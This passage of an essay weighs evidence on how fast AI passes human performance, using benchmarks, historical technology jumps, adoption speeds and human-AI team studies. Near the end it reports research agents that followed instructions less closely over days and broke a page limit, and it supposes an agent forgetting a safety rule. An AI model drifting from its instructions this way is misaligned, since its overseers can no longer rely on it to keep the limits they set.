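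A harness can also contain the human skill that the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one with as much human knowledge built in as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026. But such help may not work on new games. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness written for a familiar game, it scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Depending on the harness, AI matched people on ARC-AGI-3 one month after its release, matched them six months after, or has not matched them yet.

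Results from mathematics and programming contests show how AI compares with people who have trained hard. On the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 points on that year's problems, exactly enough for gold. That September, OpenAI reported that its AI had solved all twelve problems from the world final of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven.

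A year after OpenAI's Olympiad result, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The same model scored 7.8% on games most people can work out in a few minutes. A mathematician comparing AI with colleagues could therefore have dated human-level AI quite differently from a child comparing it with friends at these games.

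### Why the recent cases were faster

Far more money and effort now go into AI. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, and the first Go program was part of a student's thesis. The prizes for solving ARC puzzles grew from $20,000 in 2020 to over $1 million in 2024, and the companies that now lead the rankings spend far more than that. If effort explains most of the difference, the 49 years in chess reflect how far programs had to improve, and we can't infer from them how long the same improvement would take today.

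With general systems, one advance can also move AI through the human range in many tasks at once. An improvement to a chess program did nothing for Go, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the breakthrough on the foundation's first test to models that reason at length before answering, and the same change made models much more useful for programming. The paper argues that such gains come only where a model knows enough about a field and can get exact feedback on its answers, which would help to explain why AI crossed the human range so quickly in contest mathematics.

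The starting point differs as well. Chess is timed from the first complete chess program, while ARC-AGI-2 is timed from 2025, after about seventy years of AI research. Researchers design a test like this to be just beyond current systems, because a test that every model will fail for thirty years is of little use to them. The choice of starting point makes a large difference for ImageNet, where AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, but over 17 if we include the years it took to reach the untrained level.

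The ARC tests also cover a different part of the human range. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The puzzles require no schooling or practice and have no equivalent of a grandmaster. Their scores therefore show how quickly AI caught up with ordinary people, whereas in chess most of the 49 years passed between AI matching ordinary players and matching the best. The contest results are better evidence about experts, and they also show change within a year or two, but only near the top of the range.

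Some of the speed may come from practice on the tests themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers ARC uses for them, although nobody had told it which number meant which colour.

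A private set of puzzle games gives a partial check on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof that it did.

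### The tasks missing from these lists

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, and AI reached at least a high professional or expert level in all of them. The list omits tasks where AI entered the human range decades ago and still has not achieved mastery, because those crossings have no end date. This makes the typical crossing look shorter than it is.

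Suppose AI reached beginner level at ten tasks in 1990, mastered five of them in ten years, and will need sixty years for the other five. A list of mastered tasks compiled in 2020 would contain only the first five and give an average of ten years, but the average across all ten is 35 years.

The bias is worse for recent tasks. If AI reached beginner level at a task in 2022, it can appear on a 2026 list of completed crossings only if the crossing took four years or less. Such a list would show recent crossings getting shorter even if AI were crossing the human range no faster than before. To find out whether crossings are getting shorter, someone would have to choose a set of tasks in advance and follow them all, including those where AI doesn't complete the crossing.

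*AI Performance on Human Tasks* comes a little closer to this, because its author chose five areas to represent different human abilities. AI was still worse than people at one of these, handling physical objects, except in specific tasks. At another, summarising text, AI took more than 47 years to reach beginner level and 14 more to reach the level of an average person. The older lists could also be biased towards slow crossings, because researchers often chose games with famous champions, and a game has famous champions partly because people can keep improving at it for decades.

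### Passing a test and doing the job

An AI that surpasses people on a test may still do worse than them at the work the test represents. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% of cases of diabetic retinopathy on its test images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. They caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. The comparison shows that a hospital could not assume it was buying expert performance just because some program had achieved it years earlier. It does not show that any particular algorithm got worse outside the laboratory, because the algorithms were kept anonymous.

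In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which tests AI agents on long tasks in settings that resemble real workplaces. In finance, an agent may have to find what it needs among thousands of files. The tasks cover eleven fields, and each has an eight-hour limit. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them. GPT-6 Astra, which had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the more helpful harness, completed 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law.

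These results do not show how far AI is behind professionals, who would also fail some of the tasks. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in some fields. The start-ups that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in finding work that models can't do.

An AI can also score low on long tasks while being very good at each part of them. If a task needs twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes 12% of tasks. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes 54%. People could therefore keep a large lead in whole jobs for years after AI has nearly caught up on the separate skills, and then lose much of that lead after a fairly small improvement.

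## How fast earlier technologies jumped, spread and displaced

AI's record covers only a few tasks, mostly games and tests. Older technologies have much longer histories, which show how often progress jumps ahead of its trend, whether the growth rates of whole economies have changed, and how long a better machine takes to replace what people used before.

### How often technologies leap ahead of their trend

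AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected cases of sudden technological progress and measured how many years early each advance arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

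The study covered 38 trends, including bridge spans and syphilis deaths, and 12 had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of 1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor in 1987.

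Twelve out of 38 is 32%, but AI Impacts (2019) explains that its researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to an average. The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, its author supposes that a third of these would pass a stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

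*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large, robust jumps came about once per thousand years in the average trend, so a jump in any particular decade looks very unlikely. But those jumps account for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The 14% is more useful for takeoff speed, because we want to know whether the progress from human level to far beyond it will arrive all at once. Even the 14% comes from trends that people picked for their jumps, so on this evidence a leap past human level is possible but not what we should expect.

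Several of the jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Intercontinental missiles also brought a jump in speed, because a missile that coasts most of the way has to move at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent. Grace points out that someone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted that jump. AI's usefulness could jump in the same way if firms can use it unsupervised only above some level of reliability.

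Jumps were also more common in qualities that were not the main purpose of the work. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. AI companies compete hard over what their models can do, which makes AI more like the other 22 trends. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors on ImageNet, had a jump of ten years or more, although the ImageNet trend was only two years long.

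The size of a jump also depends on how we extrapolate past progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume that ships had been growing exponentially. But the largest Royal Navy ships had followed a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. It then apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. The research equation for AI can produce the same kind of curve, and the history of ships suggests that such a curve can fit two centuries of data and still fail shortly before it reaches infinity.

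A jump sometimes marks the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that someone should check. Some jumps were not followed by faster progress. After the Egyptians had built their tallest pyramids, nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built something taller.

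### What nuclear weapons can show about AI

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps in the study. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives doubled in power twice, from half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice that of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which is eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, those eleven would have taken over 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

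Atomic bombs don't appear to have made explosive power cheaper at first. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if we include the development programme. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb. By 2013 the United States was planning nuclear weapons at roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

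A technology can jump on one measure without jumping on others. Explosive power per kilogram mattered a great deal to an air force that wanted to destroy a city with one plane, but it would not have mattered to a mining company. Similarly, an AI's test scores could leap while it remained too expensive to replace many people.

Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) attributes the jump in power mainly to physics. Nuclear fuels typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. Grace also argues that a weak nuclear bomb was hardly possible, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader replied that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only ten tons of TNT. Another answered that even this weapon was very powerful for its weight, which is the measure that jumped.

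We know of no such gap in AI. Developers can train models of almost any size, and the results so far have usually improved gradually. In another post, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace warns against confusing a sudden reaction with sudden progress in technology. People who compare AI to a nuclear reaction usually have in mind the sudden start of a pile like Fermi's, but how quickly a reaction grows inside a bomb has little to do with how quickly engineers make better bombs. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, and people took centuries to improve them.

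In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares human-level AI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. He regards the atomic bomb as a more efficient version of existing bombing, because the one dropped on Hiroshima did roughly as much damage as hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo. The hydrogen bomb, which came seven years later, was about a thousand times as powerful, and a single one had more explosive power than all the bombs of the Second World War combined. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could make a comparable step past human level in less than a year.

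Aschenbrenner's history of the bombs is broadly right, though explosive power per unit of weight took longer to rise. Grace puts it at 5 million times that of TNT by 1960, about 1,100 times the figure for 1945. The comparison is a good reminder that the first famous threshold may not be the most important one, but it is weak evidence about the speed of AI takeoff. An atomic bomb sets off a hydrogen bomb, but physicists did all the design work, at human speed and with a large budget. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a takeoff in less than a year therefore has to rest on his separate argument that AI will automate AI research.

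### Has growth itself changed speed?

A new source of growth can also change the pace of a whole economy. Robin Hanson argued for gradual change in his debate with Yudkowsky, but he has also made one of the best-known cases that growth could become far faster. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treats two million years of history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. A new mode begins as a small part of the economy that grows unusually fast, and total growth speeds up once that part becomes the largest.

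Hanson fitted two models to the same data. One adds the modes together, and the other lets neighbouring modes help or replace each other, so transitions can be gradual.

| Mode | Began to dominate, in the first model | Doubling time in the first model | Doubling time in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 909 years |
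| Unnamed, between farming and industry | 1730 | 58 years | Not needed |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The second model gives industry a doubling time of only 6.3 years because it assumes that the Industrial Revolution is unfinished and that today's economy is still speeding up towards industry's full pace.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says that economies grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. He infers that if another transition followed the same pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives a slower result, from three weeks to three months. His shorter range is closer to the second model, which gives doublings every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The first model also allows a doubling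 time of one year or four years, depending on which past change we take as the guide. Hanson's forecasts from the same history therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Hanson thinks AI could start a new growth mode without becoming cleverer than people, because human labour is the main thing that modern economies lack. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. People take decades to raise and train a worker, but if a machine could do the same work, a company could make copies as fast as it could build the hardware. He estimates that this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. Falling computer prices and faster innovation in a larger economy would add to the effect.

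He also describes how steady improvement in machines could displace people suddenly. He pictures jobs as a landscape, with the most distinctly human work on high ground and the work machines do under a rising sea. If many jobs lie at nearly the same height, a small further rise floods them all. A few peaks might remain, such as personal service for rich people who want it from a human. Wages for those jobs could rise even while most people could no longer live on what they earned. Whether jobs are clustered this way is an open question, but AI's uneven record in games, puzzles and office work suggests that their heights vary more.

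The growth forecast rests on only two transitions between three modes, which is far too few to support it. We don't know whether there will be another transition, or whether it would resemble either of those. Hanson's second model puts the next one in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did. By his 2008 count, industry had already doubled output ten times, compared with nine for hunting and seven for farming. Yet he reports that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of acceleration.

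The early data are also poor. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson relies on two population estimates, and economists have largely inferred ancient output from population. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that sophisticated mathematics adds much to a verbal debate when the data are this bad. Hanson's first model still fits the data better than a single accelerating curve does, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 10%. The single curve also reaches infinite output in 2004.

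In the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode in which the economy doubles in days, and that wording is about right. Growth has sped up enormously before, so we can't rule out a faster economy just because it would be unprecedented. But the earlier transitions took centuries or millennia, and two are too few to show how long a third would take.

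### How long better machines take to displace

Even when a new machine is clearly better, older ones can stay in use for decades. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, gives the standard example. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

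Part of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. A firm with a sound old factory had little reason to knock it down. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors, some forty years after the power stations opened.

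Tractors took even longer to replace horses. An American inventor built a working petrol tractor in 1892, but in 1920 some six million American farms had only about 246,000 tractors. The number of horses and mules had peaked at about 26 million shortly before. Tractors did not outnumber them until 1954, and about three million of the animals were left in 1960.

Farmers may have had good reason to wait before buying tractors. Early tractors could pull a plough but were little use for weeding between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) that most of the delay arose because tractors were still improving and farm wages were too low to make a labour-saving machine worth buying. If they are right, the tractor was not yet the better choice for farmers during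 much of what people call slow adoption. An AI that reached full competence quickly would remove that part of the delay.

Displacement can also be complete, as it was for horses. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but it had to earn more than its feed and care cost. Unlike horses, people can find other ways to earn a living, vote and own machines. But being able to do a job doesn't protect a worker once there is a cheaper way to do it, as with the letter-writer whose hour is worth only six minutes of an AI's time.

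### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They expect adoption to limit the speed of change, because companies have to reorganise work, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, regulators will also insist on evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

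Critics replied that people can start using a chatbot without waiting for anyone to rebuild a factory. In a joint essay later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several writers who expect much faster change agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that a system with that ability, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether and when such a system will exist. History can't settle that, because no earlier machine had a plausible chance of doing nearly everything people can.

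Figures on current AI use support both sides. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 18% of firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that rate, about six percentage points a year, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after the release of ChatGPT. Electric motors took almost forty years from the first power stations to account for half of factory power.

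The two measures are not equivalent, because a firm counts as a user even if AI does only a tiny part of its work, while the factory figure is the share of power that came from electricity. A fairer comparison would use the share of tasks that firms have handed to AI, which is surely much lower than 22%. The straight line is also a simplification, since adoption often speeds up before it levels off.

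Individuals have adopted AI much faster. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after IBM launched its first one. A computer was expensive in 1984, while a chatbot needs only a device that most people already own. But the same surveys found that people used generative AI for only about 6% of their working hours.

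Slow adoption limits impact takeoff much more than capability takeoff, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it is ready, without convincing a hospital or a law firm to buy it. Widespread use still helps developers improve their models, since customers provide money and show them where models fail. But the Census figures could rise slowly while a few companies make very fast progress internally, and the rest of the economy might then adopt much better systems than the ones it has been slow to adopt so far.

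### Technologies that help to build their successors

None of the ten jumps in AI Impacts' study came from a machine that designed a better version of itself. Electric motors did run the tools that made more motors, and engineers use computers to design faster chips. But people still did part of the work in both cases, so human inventors set the pace, much as the steps done by people limit the speed of a partly automated laboratory.

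Hanson's growth modes come closest to the feedback people expect from AI. Farming fed more people, who came up with more ideas, and industry paid for more scientists and engineers. Growth sped up each time, although every new inventor still took about twenty years to raise and educate. If AI could do the inventing, that delay would shrink to the time needed to train a model and make chips for it. This is a good reason to think AI could improve faster than any earlier technology.

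AI could also speed up its own adoption, unlike the electric motor, which could not redesign the factories that used it. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and teach employees how to use it. This would help most in offices, where adopting AI is largely office work. Hospitals would still have to wait for clinical trial results, and manufacturers would still have to construct their buildings.

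## What people still add once AI draws level

Most firms that adopt AI first give it to the staff who already do the work. Those staff keep an advantage for as long as a person working with AI does better than the AI would alone. Chess players compared the two long before most employers had a reason to.

### Chess teams after 1997

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player consults a computer before moving. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and they drew 3–3. Typically the player thought of a plan, the program checked it for blunders, and the player chose between moves that the program rated equally.

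In 2005 a series of online "freestyle" chess tournaments began, open to any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first one against a field that included grandmasters. Their skill at running chess programs apparently mattered more than skill at chess. That year the German correspondence player Arno Nickel, whose ordinary rating never rose above 2,128, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer. Correspondence players can take days over a move and check their ideas with chess programs, so Nickel had beaten a stronger computer with the help of a weaker one.

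The human contribution then faded, though nobody can say exactly when it ended. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others saw little advantage in adding a person to a chess program. In 2017 a program won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best entry with a human came third. Kasparov said that year that a well-run team of humans and programs could still beat the best programs. If people stopped helping between 2013 and 2017, they stayed useful for 16 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, or 7 to 11 years after programs passed the highest human rating.

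Neither date is firm, since one rests on observers' opinion and the other on a single tournament. Thinking time also complicates any comparison. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4 to analyse freestyle and computer-only games, but its computer-only games come from events with time limits ranging from semi-rapid to three and a half hours per player. Nearly all top correspondence games now end in draws, so even if a human did improve the play, the results would rarely show it.

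In Go, people may have remained useful as partners to AI for a year at most after it drew level. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol in March 2016, but by January 2017 a newer version had won 60 online games in a row against professionals. The one-year estimate is only a guess from these results, because there were too few contests between human-AI teams and programs to test it.

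### When a person's corrections help

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern outside games. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64. A study that only compares people with and without AI can therefore report a success even if the AI would have done better alone.

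Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
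| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. In that arrangement:

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + errors the person corrects − right answers the person spoils

With the hotel reviews, people changed four more answers per hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more per hundred than they made wrong, so they must have caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred.

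*AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives an example of how human and machine errors differ. In the 2015 ImageNet test, people confused dog breeds or didn't know that a category existed, while the program failed on pictures that required some understanding of context.

By the same arithmetic, a person can stop being helpful without getting any worse. Suppose a checker catches half of an AI's errors but also makes 2% of its right answers wrong.

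| AI alone | Errors corrected, per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 13.5 | 1.5 | 85.0% |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.8 | 93.2% |
| 96% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 97.5% |

This checker greatly improves the weakest AI's results, adds almost nothing when the AI is 96% accurate, and makes results worse when it is 99% accurate. A sensible checker would overrule a better AI less often, which would delay the point at which checking makes results worse. But the errors that remain may be harder to spot, and people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking.

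Combining people and AI worked better on tasks in which people produced something, such as a text or an image, than on choices from a fixed list. Combinations gained 0.19 standard deviations on the creative tasks and lost 0.27 on the choices, but the gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but they are too few to show that this works better than checking.

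These experiments are dated, since nearly all of them used AI far weaker than today's, but a trial with GPT-4 found much the same in medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and let a randomly chosen half use the model. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but most of that lead disappeared when doctors used the model themselves.

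The trial tested only part of a doctor's job. The cases came with the history, examination and test results already written up, so nobody had to work out what to ask a confused patient. A doctor might still add a lot when gathering that information, even if the model is better at reasoning from the notes.

### Persuading people

More recent experiments have compared AI with people who are among the best at what they do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who was trying to raise that number. The study included four experiments, one of them about donations, with 6,923 participants in total.

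AI changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 points more than the best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After eight hours of this, the debaters used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

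The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Accuracy hardly mattered, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

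The AI probably argued about as well as a champion, sentence for sentence, but it was much faster. If this holds for other work, people may lose their lead as soon as AI matches the quality of their work, because AI is already faster and people can't catch up in speed by practicing.

AI also had a larger effect on behaviour. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

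All the conversations took place in writing, between strangers, with volunteers. The canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than a stranger. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study did not test a debater who could use AI during the conversation, so it doesn't show whether a champion debater would add anything to a human-AI team.

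### Choosing what to do next

Research judgement is harder to test than persuasion, because it can take months to learn that a project was a bad idea, whereas a change in someone's opinion shows quickly.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small test of this judgement. The company selected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026, all of them points where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

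Anthropic admits that this is not a fair contest, because the company picked moments when the person had made a poor choice. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, we can work out how often researchers would have to choose badly for the model to match them overall. With p as the share of poor choices:

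0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.50, so p ≈ 0.68

Researchers would have to go wrong at about two thirds of these moments, which seems unlikely. But the 20% is unfair to the models for the same reason that the 64% is unfair to people. The judge knew how each session had turned out, and luck can make a sensible step fail or a careless one succeed. The rise from 51% to 64% on the same moments is better evidence than either level alone, although the judge was a model from the same company as the models it judged.

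In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement over several days. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for its experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any other submission. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

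The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They solved every technical problem they met except one software bug. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents lacked a sense of when an idea had received a fair test. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with trivial complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

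Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that change will be slow. Still, a second attempt at one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since, but nobody has published a repeat with them.

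Agents do far better when someone else has defined success. In another experiment Anthropic describes, two researchers spent about a week looking for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. They recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

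Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that most AI progress comes from routine cycles of scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which need little taste. The next-step test is some evidence that AI's taste is improving, but the rejected papers suggest that running a good project is much harder for AI than picking a good next step.

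### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test judgement with an exact score, usually the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, where lower is better. Models had already passed the public. Extending the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI is already better than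 experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Even a forecaster who has fallen behind can be worth keeping, because forecasts are easy to average. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to choose the weights. If neither forecaster leans consistently in one direction, the best average gives the weaker one some weight whenever:

correlation between their errors < AI's typical error ÷ person's typical error

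If the AI's typical error is half the person's, averaging in the person's estimate can help as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two estimates reduces the AI's typical error by about 11%. Once the AI's error is a tenth of the person's, the reduction with unrelated errors is only about 0.5%, and hardly anyone would pay a forecaster for that. On this reasoning, people's contribution shrinks gradually after AI passes them, provided nobody lets them overrule it.

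### Which advantages are shrinking

The evidence is much better for some of the remaining advantages than for others.

| What people may still do better | Recent evidence | Is the advantage shrinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience | Best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in six months | Yes, quickly |
| Choosing the next step in research | AI beat poor human choices 51% of the time, then 64%, but lost to most good ones | Probably |
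| Judging which problems and results matter | Two rejected papers, with no earlier test to compare | Unknown, still large |
| Reliability over long work | Best agent finished 12% of the workplace tasks in GDPx, but time horizons keep doubling | Yes, from far behind |
| Tacit and local knowledge | Almost no direct comparisons | Unknown |

The two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also had trouble with long work. They followed explicit instructions less closely as the days passed, and both submitted papers over the conference's nine-page limit. A person could fix an overlong paper in an afternoon, but an agent that forgot a safety rule five days into a project would be a more serious problem. A firm that needs people to watch for such lapses does not save much labour by using agents.

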